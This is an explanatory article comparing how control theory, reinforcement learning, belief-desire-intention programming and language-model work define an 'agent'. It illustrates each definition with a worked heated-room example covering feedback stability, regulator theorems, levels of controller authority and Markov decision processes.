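# What counts as an AI agent: definitions from control theory, reinforcement learning, belief-desire-intention systems and language models

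## Why one word has several technical meanings

In computer science and engineering, an agent is, roughly, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Engineers have made this idea precise in at least four ways. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine or process near a desired state, as a car's cruise control does, and control engineers usually say "controller" rather than "agent". In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming produces software that keeps explicit records of its beliefs about the world, the outcomes it should bring about and the plans it has committed to. In the most recent work, a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code, chooses the steps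 of a task and calls other software to carry them out.

A system can count as an agent in one of these fields and not in another, and researchers who share the word may be studying things with little in common. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, gives the example of two papers from the same AI conference that both had the word in their titles. One connected several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other used reinforcement learning to train agents for open-ended tasks such as hide and seek. Bent argues that a test built for one kind of agent may not suit the other, and that policymakers may rely on obsolete or incomplete definitions.

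### The loop that the four fields share

All four fields work with the same basic arrangement. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, carries it out, and then receives a new observation, which depends partly on what it has just done. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, writes the process as a sequence:

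$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

Each $S$ is the state of the surroundings as the agent receives it, each $A$ is an action, and each $R$ is a reward, the score for that step. Without the $R$s, the same sequence describes a thermostat. It also describes a language-model agent, though more happens between observation and action. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) divides that cycle into a partial observation, an update to memory, a plan the model produces before it acts, an action through a software tool, and feedback that enters the next round.

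Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed-loop control, because the system's outputs change its later inputs. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2022) distinguishes this from open-loop control, in which the action does not depend on the state of the thing being controlled. A heater on a simple timer is open-loop because it runs from six to eight regardless of the room's temperature.

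Every version of the loop has an environment, which is everything outside the agent that it observes or acts on, and an agent-environment boundary, which is the line between the two. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places whatever the agent cannot change at will outside the agent, so a robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment even though they are part of the machine. One of its exercises is to decide whether the boundary for someone driving a car should be at the pedals and steering wheel, the tyres, the muscles, or the choice of where to go.

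A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every observation or history of observations. A goal is the outcome the behaviour aims at, and the four fields express it in different forms, from a target temperature to an English sentence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human approval or intervention. A system can have a good deal of autonomy without being able to set its own goal. A thermostat, for example, may run all winter without anyone touching it, but it cannot change its target temperature.

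### One problem in two vocabularies

Control theory and reinforcement learning overlap so far that much of their vocabulary translates word for word. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists eighteen pairs of equivalent terms, to spare readers from one field confusion over the other. Bertsekas writes "system" where many control engineers write "plant", their name for the machine or process under control; *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* matches "plant" with "environment" directly. The pairs that matter most are these:

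| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | In a heated room |
|---|---|---|
| plant, or system | environment | the room, the heater and the weather |
| controller | agent | the program that sets the heater |
| control, or control signal | action | the heater setting |
| feedback control law | policy | the rule that turns a temperature into a setting |
| cost | reward, with the sign reversed | a penalty for each degree away from the target |

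The last row is simple arithmetic. A room three degrees too cold can incur a cost of 3 or earn a reward of −3. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) extends this to a whole run of the system:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right]$$

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right] = -J(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $r_t = -c_t$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. A control engineer minimizing $J$ and a reinforcement learning researcher maximizing $V$ are looking for the same policy. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), a lecture script with a similar table, calls the two ideas "trivially equivalent".

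*Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains in a footnote that it uses the reinforcement learning terms "agent", "environment" and "action" because they are meaningful to a wider audience than the engineers' terms.

In the early 1990s, Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning to control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, which divided control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the objective is to follow a reference, such as a set temperature. In optimal control, the objective is to maximise or minimise some measure of the system's behaviour, and the paper's title places reinforcement learning in this class. An ordinary thermostat is a regulator, since it follows its setting and computes no long-run cost. Under the translation table, a thermostat can still be called an agent, but this leaves open whether it does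 the same kind of thing as a program that learns.

### How the word spread

Cybernetics, a field of the 1940s that studied control and communication in both animals and machines, described the feedback loop between an agent and its surroundings before it used the word "agent". *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined an object's output as a change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as an outside event that modifies it. The paper explained one kind of purposeful behaviour, such as that of a target-seeking torpedo, as negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides the next movement. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the path of enemy aircraft. Engineers already knew negative feedback from steam-engine governors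 and domestic thermostats. In Pickering's account, the new step was to apply it to machines, animals and people alike.

The 1943 paper discusses objects, machines and servomechanisms, but never agents. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) uses the word in its everyday sense, for a railway signalman who is "not altogether a free agent" because the equipment blocks some combinations of levers. A few lines later, it describes the house thermostat as a chain of feedback with no human link in it.

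The use of "agent" in artificial intelligence has a different origin. Bent identifies *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) as the first indexed publication to use the term. It proposed building programs from a single kind of unit, the actor, "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Actors do everything by sending one another messages, and a function, a database or even a number can be an actor. Each actor also has an "intention", but here the word means a check that an incoming message meets the right conditions, which is quite different from what BDI programmers later meant by it. The actor model emphasizes separate units that communicate, and it doesn't require a target or a measured error.

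That emphasis suited distributed artificial intelligence, which divides a problem among several cooperating programs. *Agentic Discovery* (2025) traces the popular use of "agent" to this field in the 1980s. Mainstream AI researchers adopted the word in the second half of the decade. By the time Wooldridge and Jennings published *Intelligent agents* in 1995, people in robotics, data communications and interface design were also using it, and the consultancy Ovum was predicting an agent industry worth some US$3.5 billion by 2000. One definition at the time allowed an agent to be as simple as a subroutine.

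Wooldridge and Jennings repeated a remark that Carl Hewitt, of the actor paper, had made at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They wrote that disagreement over terminology hardly matters if many people are building useful applications, but warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. They set out a weak and a strong notion of agency, which are described below with BDI systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of the same year gave students a broader definition, close to the control engineer's loop.

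Reinforcement learning researchers also widely adopted the word "agent"; Bent's examples date from 1997 and 1998. These researchers defined it precisely as the part of a mathematical model that selects actions and receives reward.

Language models brought the next change, after 2022. At first, on Bent's account, researchers put the models inside existing reinforcement learning experiments, to plan or to handle language. Then they began to treat the language-model system as the agent, and soon afterwards gave the name to all sorts of pipelines that join models to tools or data. The software developer Simon Willison asked people on Twitter for definitions and received 211, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quoted Hewitt's remark once more, thirty years on, and settled on this: "An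 LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." ("LLM" is short for large language model.)

Willison believed that engineers who build with language models had by then mostly converged on that meaning, while business people often still meant a replacement for human staff. Even among specialists the agreement looks partial. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), requires agents to use feedback from the world to adapt their policy, a condition missing from Willison's definition. Bent thinks the word needs redefining, with minimum requirements and a graded scale.

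### One room, four systems

Wiener's thermostat suggests a simple case on which to try the definitions. Suppose that it is 5 °C outside and that the people who use a room want it at 20 °C. The room loses 0.1 °C per hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside air, and the heater can add at most 2 °C per hour. If $T$ is the room's temperature and $u$ the heater's contribution in degrees per hour, then

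$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1\,(T - 5) + u, \qquad 0 \le u \le 2.$$

The same physical limits apply whoever or whatever runs the heater. At the target of 20 °C, the room loses 1.5 °C per hour, so holding that temperature takes three-quarters of the heater's capacity. At full power, the room warms by only 0.5 °C per hour at that point and can never get above 25 °C. A room that starts at 5 °C needs almost fourteen hours of full power to reach the target.

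Version (a) is a fixed controller. It measures the temperature and computes the heater setting from the difference between that reading and 20 °C, using a formula that an engineer chose at installation and that never changes.

Version (b) is a reinforcement learner. At each step it receives the temperature, chooses a heater setting and then receives a reward, a number that falls as the room gets further from 20 °C. It starts with a poor policy and adjusts it over many days to collect more reward in the long run.

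Version (c) is a BDI program. At one o'clock, its stored beliefs include that the room is at 17 °C and that a meeting starts there at six. One of its desires is for the room to be at 20 °C for meetings. It selects a plan from its library to heat the room at full power from now until it reaches 20 °C, which will take a little under five hours. That plan becomes an intention, which means the program keeps to it without reconsidering at every step but drops it if, for example, someone cancels the meeting.

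Version (d) contains a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its instructions, tools and permissions. The model is instructed in English to keep the room at 20 °C when people are using it. It can call calendar, weather and heater tools. It might look up the day's bookings, check the forecast, set the heater, read the temperature an hour later and decide what to do next.

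Engineers from the four fields could agree on every fact about these systems and still disagree about which of them are agents. The disagreement affects what a tester should measure and whom the law should hold responsible if the heating fails and a pipe bursts. Part of it is about whether agency depends on how a system works inside or on an observer's decision to describe the system as pursuing something. It is also unsettled whether an agent must have goals of its own or change with experience, since people chose the 20 °C target in all four versions and only version (b) has to learn. In version (d), "the agent" could mean the model alone, the model with its harness, or the whole installation down to the heater. The fields may also differ on whether agency is all or nothing or a matter of degree, with even the fixed controller somewhere on the scale.

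## An agent as anything that closes a feedback loop

Under the broadest engineering definition, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a way that changes what it senses next. Thermostats, worms and self-driving cars all qualify. The argument for such a broad definition is that these systems tend to fail in the same few ways, and the same mathematics predicts when they will.

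### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues arrived at this class in 1943 by dividing up behaviour. They first set aside passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object, in which the object supplies none of the energy. They called the remaining, active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but did not think that every machine met the definition. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards a final state. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose but can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works.

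The target-seeking torpedo meets this definition because negative feedback steers it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. Philosophers had distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a future goal the cause of a present action. Negative feedback avoids this problem because the present error causes the action.

Animals and machines that fit this definition can also share a fault. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, the light's new position produces a stronger correction the other way. If that correction overshoots too, the swings grow until the machine misses altogether. The paper compares this with a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely while carrying a glass of water to the mouth.

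Textbook definitions of "agent" are looser. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 definition, which covers "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors (actuators). Russell and Norvig added that the notion of an agent is "meant to be a tool for analyzing systems ...". On that reading, an engineer who calls a thermostat an agent is choosing a way to analyze it, and the choice is good if the analysis is useful.

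David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent even more broadly, as "something that acts in an environment", in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Their examples are a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, a lamp, a program that buys and sells, and a corporation. An ordinary lamp lights the room but senses nothing, so this definition includes things that close no feedback loop.

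Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They require an agent to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to act so as to affect what it senses in future. That agenda can include goals that a designer built in. They accept that the thermostat qualifies as an agent, and put it at the low end of the scale, with "one or two senses, a single action, and an absurdly simple control structure". Humans and some animals are at the high end.

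### The heater worked through

Version (a) of the heating system shows what this simple control structure can and cannot do. In its plainest form it is a proportional controller, which sets the heater in proportion to the error:

$$u = 0.4\,(20 - T)$$

The number 0.4 is the gain, meaning that each degree of error produces 0.4 °C per hour of heating, up to the heater's limit of 2 °C per hour. The formula gives a value above that limit whenever the room is below 15 °C, so a room that starts at 5 °C gets full power for about seven hours before the heating becomes proportional to the error.

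The temperature stops changing when the heat coming in equals the heat being lost:

$$0.4\,(20 - T) = 0.1\,(T - 5) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 8.5 = 0.5\,T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = 17$$

So the room settles at 17 °C, three degrees below the target, where the heater supplies 1.2 °C per hour and the room loses the same amount. The formula produces heat only in response to an error, so at 20 °C it would turn the heater off. A higher gain reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. For a gain $K$ the remaining error is $1.5/(0.1+K)$, which is still 0.7 °C when $K = 2$.

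The usual remedy is integral action, a second term that adds up the error over time. With $e = 20 - T$,

$$u = 0.4\,e + 0.05\int e\,dt$$

The room can now come to rest only if the integral has stopped changing, which requires $e = 0$. At that point the proportional term contributes nothing, and the integral term supplies the whole 1.5 °C per hour that the room needs. To check that the room does get there, substitute this $u$ into the room's equation and differentiate once:

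$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + 0.5\,\frac{de}{dt} + 0.05\,e = 0$$

The solutions are combinations of $e^{-0.14t}$ and $e^{-0.36t}$, and both die away, so the 3 °C error goes to zero. (On a cold start the integral would keep growing while the heater was already at full power, and practical controllers freeze it until the heater is back within its limits.)

Now suppose that the thermometer's readings reach the proportional controller $\tau$ hours late. Write $x = T - 17$ for the distance from the resting temperature. Then

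$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.1\,x(t) - 0.4\,x(t-\tau)$$

With a short delay, any disturbance dies out. With a long one, the heater is still responding to cold that has passed, and the swings grow. On the boundary between the two the room swings steadily, at some frequency $\omega$, without growing or shrinking. Substituting $x = e^{i\omega t}$ and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions:

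$$0.1 + 0.4\cos\omega\tau = 0, \qquad \omega = 0.4\sin\omega\tau$$

From the first, $\cos\omega\tau = -0.25$, so $\omega\tau \approx 1.823$ radians and $\sin\omega\tau \approx 0.968$. The second then gives $\omega \approx 0.387$ radians per hour, and

$$\tau = \frac{1.823}{0.387} \approx 4.7 \text{ hours}$$

Above that delay the loop is unstable. The room's temperature begins to swing with a period of about sixteen hours, and the swings widen until the heater's limits cap them. The corrections arrive too late and push the wrong way, which is also why the 1943 paper's light-following machine oscillates.

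### What control engineers test

Those calculations are simple versions of standard tests. Tracking error is the difference between the measured temperature and the target. Disturbance rejection is how well the loop keeps the temperature steady when something outside changes, such as the weather. Stability margins are how much extra delay or gain the loop can take before it reaches the boundary just derived. With a one-hour delay, for example, the gain could rise from 0.4 to about 1.6 before the swings began to grow, a gain margin of four.

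| | Gain 0.4 | Gain 2 | Gain 0.4 with integral action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting temperature | 17 °C | 19.3 °C | 20 °C |
| Lasting fall when the outside air cools from 5 °C to 2 °C | 0.6 °C | 0.1 °C | none |
| Longest delay before instability | 4.7 hours | 49 minutes | 3.7 hours |

A heater locked at one setting would let the room cool by 3 °C in that cold spell, so even the simplest feedback prevents four-fifths of the drop. With integral action, the room still cools by nearly half a degree about four hours after the weather changes, then recovers. Each improvement in accuracy reduces the loop's tolerance of delay, so engineers report the margins alongside the errors.

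A Lyapunov certificate is a proof that the system will settle, and it covers every starting point at once. The engineer looks for a quantity that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and shows that it always falls. For the proportional controller without delay, $V = (T-17)^2$ works:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2\,(T-17)\,\frac{dT}{dt} = 2\,(T-17)\cdot\bigl(-0.5\,(T-17)\bigr) = -V$$

This holds between 15 °C and 20 °C. Outside that range the heater is at one of its limits, and $V$ still falls but at a different rate. The proof assumes that the equation describes the room accurately, so it no longer applies if someone props a window open or the sensor sticks.

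These tests give the broad definition much of its value. They produce numerical results for any loop whose dynamics and target can be written down. However, they take the target as given, so they cannot show whether 20 °C was a sensible choice.

### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Neither controller above represents the weather. An engineer could build one that does by fitting an outdoor thermometer and setting the heater directly to $0.1 \times (20 - 5) = 1.5$. In principle, this system never has to wait for an error before adjusting the heater. But if an open window raises the loss rate from 0.1 to 0.12, the room settles at 17.5 °C, and the system does not correct it.

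In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) preferred controllers that respond to the causes of error. They called correction in response to error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", because the controller can't act until the error has occurred. Their larger claim, stated in the title, was that a good regulator must model the system it regulates.

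In their proof, $S$ is the events in the system, $R$ the regulator's responses and $Z$ the outcomes, which $R$ and $S$ jointly determine. A best regulator minimizes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how widely the outcomes are spread. Suppose that such a regulator sometimes responds to the same event $s$ in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards one of them would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was the best. All its responses to $s$ must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a function from $S$ to $R$ that gives one response for each event, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

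The slogan is stronger than the result Conant and Ashby proved. They conceded that some equally good regulators are not models, and described those as unnecessarily complex. A bigger problem is their loose definition of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it allows a constant function, which gives the same response to every event, and that having a deterministic policy is poor evidence of having a model. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a room that is always at 5 °C scores as well as one that is always at 20 °C. John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), an argument against machine consciousness, still accepts the theorem in full and describes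 a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend a version of the claim by changing what it means to have a model. They start from a set of acceptable states, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C, and call a system a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it stays in that set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as readings arrive. The model is part of the observer's interpretation, in the spirit of Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", and it may be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop. A doorstop has a single internal state, so the belief the observer assigns to it (roughly, that the door is where it should be and will stay there) never changes. A detective,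 whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme.

Richens and colleagues have a stronger result, but it concerns a much more capable kind of agent. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, whose probabilities do not change over time and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy and accepts goals made up of up to $n$ steps in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. Under those conditions, anyone who can query the policy can work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

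$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a series of choices. Suppose that an hour at full power takes the room from 17 °C to 18 °C nine times in ten. The experimenter tells the agent to bring the room to 17 °C and then run the heater at full power for an hour, and to do this a hundred times. With its first action, the agent must choose between two goals, reaching 18 °C at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. As $k$ increases, a competent agent switches goals when $k$ is near 90, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from the switching point. With $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an error below 0.15 for goals of 11 steps and below 0.05 for goals of 101 steps.

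In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent the researchers trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that the policy of an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action gives no information about the probabilities, even if the agent does this perfectly.

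Later work relaxes the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. The goals must be stated in terms of the environment's real states, because an agent whose goals refer only to its observations can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the guarantee on every goal with one on average performance, and notes that no such theorem can show that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

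Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it. The thermostat is well outside their theorem because it accepts only one form of goal. A system can close a loop and regulate well without containing a model in any demanding sense, so engineers who want "agent" to imply a model of the world have to add that requirement.

### Agency as authority over the controller

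Some control theorists now use "agency" to mean something narrower than closing a feedback loop. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define it as the authority to make decisions about the controller itself while it runs. They list four things a system might be able to change: the controller's parameters, the choice among several controllers, the architecture that connects the components, and the objective. A system has agency over whichever of these its own internal processes determine.

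Autonomy, on this account, is the ability to produce control signals without outside intervention under a fixed arrangement. Version (a) is as autonomous in this sense as a heating controller can be, but it has no agency, because an engineer settled its gain, its formula, its wiring and its target at installation. Eslami and Yu arrange the possibilities in five cumulative levels:

| Level | What the system can change while running | In the heated room |
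|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | the gain and the target stay as installed |
| 2 | its parameters and memory | it raises its own gain if the room warms too slowly |
| 3 | which ready-made controller or tool it uses | it switches from a warm-up controller to one that holds the temperature |
| 4 | how the components connect | it inserts a weather forecaster ahead of the controller |
| 5 | its objective and the design of the controller | it lowers the target to 18 °C to save fuel |

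The learner in version (b) is at level 2. The language model in version (d) reaches level 3 by selecting tools, and goes higher if its harness lets it rearrange them or revise the target. The paper defines the lowest "level of agency" as having no agency.

Applying the scheme requires deciding what counts as a parameter. The integral term in version (a) stores a number that changes all day, yet engineers regard the controller as fixed because its formula never changes. Similarly, one can describe any controller that adjusts its own gain as a fixed rule acting on a larger set of stored numbers. Eslami and Yu's levels are therefore clearest where the designers have already separated the control rule from the parts that adjust it.

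The reason for ranking systems this way is that each kind of authority puts stability at risk. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which a Lyapunov function falls while everything is fixed. Adapting the parameters at rate $\rho$ lowers this to $\gamma - L_\theta\rho$, where $L_\theta$ measures how sensitive the function is to the parameters. Switching does damage in a different way. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and a state that looks nearly settled by one may look up to $\nu$ times worse by the next. The system has to stay with each controller long enough to work off that jump. Eslami and Yu prove that it will settle if the average time between switches, $\tau_a$, satisfies

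$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\rho}$$

The simulated example has $\gamma = 0.609$, $\nu = 2.2$ and $L_\theta = 0.8$. Without adaptation, switching is safe if the average gap between switches is above 1.30 seconds. Without switching, adaptation at a rate of 0.15 is safe. Combining them requires an average gap of 1.61 seconds, so a system that adapts at this rate and switches every 1.4 seconds has no guarantee, although it would have one with either mechanism alone. When adaptation is faster, the disturbance from one switch may still be present at the next, and repeated switches can then increase it until the loop diverges. A program that always picks whichever controller looks best at the moment can cause this, even though each choice seems reasonable.

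Delay uses up the same margin, as does changing the architecture or the objective. Eslami and Yu treat $\gamma$ as a budget that has to cover every such cost at once:

$$C_{\text{adapt}} + C_{\text{revise}} + C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{switch}} + C_{\text{rewire}} < \gamma$$

Here $C_{\text{adapt}}$ is the $L_\theta\rho$ above, and $C_{\text{revise}}$ is a similar term for revising the design and objective. $C_{\text{delay}}$ is proportional to the total delay from sensing, reasoning and tool calls. $C_{\text{switch}}$ (for switching controllers) and $C_{\text{rewire}}$ (for reconfiguring the architecture) each have the form $\ln\nu/\tau_a$, so they shrink as these changes become rarer. The state converged in the simulation that stayed within the budget and diverged in the one that exceeded it, which had faster adaptation, a switch every 0.4 seconds and a delay of 0.2 seconds.

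This supports the theory less than it seems. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. The adapting parameter also does not appear in the equation Eslami and Yu print for the simulated system, so switching and delay must have caused the divergence, and the simulation does not test the effect of adaptation. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that quantities such as $L_\theta$ may be hard to bound when a language model makes the decisions.

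One of their remedies, hysteresis, is already used in many household thermostats. It uses two thresholds instead of one, for instance turning the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures, the room in the example cools by at most 1.55 °C per hour and warms more slowly, so at least 39 minutes pass between switches.

### Does the definition exclude anything?

Critics of the broad definition complain that it counts everything as an agent. The complaint is nearly right about Poole and Mackworth's wording, which covers even a lamp. Franklin and Graesser make the same point about Russell and Norvig's definition. They argue that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent.

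Requiring a closed loop excludes the heater on a timer, since the room's temperature has no effect on it, and the doorstop, which senses nothing. Franklin and Graesser rule out a payroll program because its output doesn't normally affect what it reads later, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. They rule out an ordinary spell checker for the same reasons, but think one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might well qualify. Rosenblueth and colleagues' test, that error relative to a goal must steer the behaviour, also excludes the clock and the roulette wheel. An engineer can test for a loop by opening a window and seeing whether the heater responds.

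The remaining class is still enormous and includes refrigerators and the float valve in a toilet cistern. A law that used this definition unchanged would cover both. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class is "too large to be useful as is" and treat it as a starting point, to which people add further properties, such as learning, mobility or communication, for particular purposes. This answers the objection that the definition is empty, but it also means that people must distinguish one agent from another mostly by the added properties.

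Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think this starting point is wrong. They argue that a thermostat merely reacts and that most people would not call it a true agent. They propose, as a minimum condition, that a system's own activity must change the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. The paper inconsistently groups thermostats with memoryless systems in one passage and with systems that have memory but fixed rules in another, but neither group meets the condition. Version (a) fails it however well it holds the room at 20 °C, while version (b) meets it because it revises its own policy.

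## An agent as a learner that maximises reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent changes its behaviour because some of its actions have brought more reward than others. Sutton and Barto require such a learner to be able to sense the state of its environment to some extent, to take actions that affect that state, and to have one or more goals relating to it. A thermostat arguably meets all three requirements. Version (b) of the heating system differs from version (a) in the form of its goal and in how the program uses that goal.

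### The formal definition

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| states | $s$ | cold, warm |
| actions | $a$ | heat, off |
| transition probabilities | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | the chance that a cold room is warm after a day's heating |
| reward | $r(s, a, s')$ | 1 for a warm room, less the cost of any heating |
| discount factor | $\gamma$ | how much tomorrow's reward counts today |

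"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on how the designer describes the state, which must include all information about the past that matters for the future. For example, if the walls store heat, the air temperature alone does not predict tomorrow's temperature, so the state must also include the temperature of the walls.

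The agent tries to maximize its expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It obeys the Bellman equation, by which a state is worth the next reward plus the discounted worth of the state that follows:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

### The room as a two-state problem

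Let each step be a day, so that a day's heating leaves the room warm and a day without heating leaves it cold. (With the heater off, the room described earlier falls from 20 °C to about 6 °C in 24 hours.) A warm room earns 1, heating costs 0.4, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Heating every day then earns 0.6 a day, which is worth

$$0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.9^2 \times 0.6 + \cdots = \frac{0.6}{1 - 0.9} = 6$$

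If the room starts cold, never heating is worth 0, so the best policy is to heat. If the cost of heating rises to 1.2, each heated day earns −0.2 and always heating is worth −2, so the best policy is to leave the heater off, even though the room, the heater and the learning program are the same. Version (a) would heat in both cases because its formula doesn't include the cost of heating.

In this simple room an agent could ignore the future and still choose correctly. Now suppose that the heater is weak, and that a day's heating warms a cold room only one time in four, although it always keeps a warm room warm. At a cost of 0.4, the first day's expected reward is $0.25 - 0.4 = -0.15$, so an agent with $\gamma = 0$ never starts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $v$ of heating from cold satisfies

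$$v = 0.25\,(0.6 + 0.9 \times 6) + 0.75\,(-0.4 + 0.9\,v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \approx 3.7$$

This agent accepts several days of losses to reach a warm room. The two choices are equally good at $\gamma = 0.5$, so the discount factor is part of the goal too.

### An agent as a function of its history

Many environments do not reveal their full state, and researchers often use a more general definition. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$. A history is a sequence of alternating actions and observations, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all histories. An agent $\lambda$ and an environment $e$ are then two functions:

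$$\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

Here $\Delta$ stands for probability distributions over a set. The agent maps the history so far to probabilities for its next action, and the environment maps the history and that action to probabilities for the next observation. Abel and colleagues accept that this definition leaves "no real distinction between an agent and a policy".

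The definition is in current use. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) uses the same pair of functions, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar definition to language-model agents. In the latter, the model's parameters are the policy and the actions are mostly text.

Version (a) is also a function of this kind. So is a heater jammed at full power, which ignores its history, so the general form covers even more than the closed-loop definition. It includes neither learning nor reward. Both belong to the reinforcement learning problem, which is to find an available agent that performs best in a given environment by a given measure of reward. Abel and colleagues describe this as a problem for the agent's designer.

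The reward also has to be fixed independently of the behaviour. If every reward is zero, every policy has a value of zero and all of them are optimal, including the jammed heater's. Benthall and Clark (2025), of the software vendor Monitaur, object in *Validity Is What You Need* that definitions based on maximising are less precise than they look, since there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use the zero reward as part of their argument that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. An engineer who knows what number version (b) receives can avoid this problem, but an observer who sees only the heater's behaviour cannot.

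### Why the reward lies outside the agent

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes the reward, even if a chip in the same box computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* adds that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. The learner in version (b) may know exactly how the reward depends on temperature and cost and still be unable to maximise it, just as someone can know everything about how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

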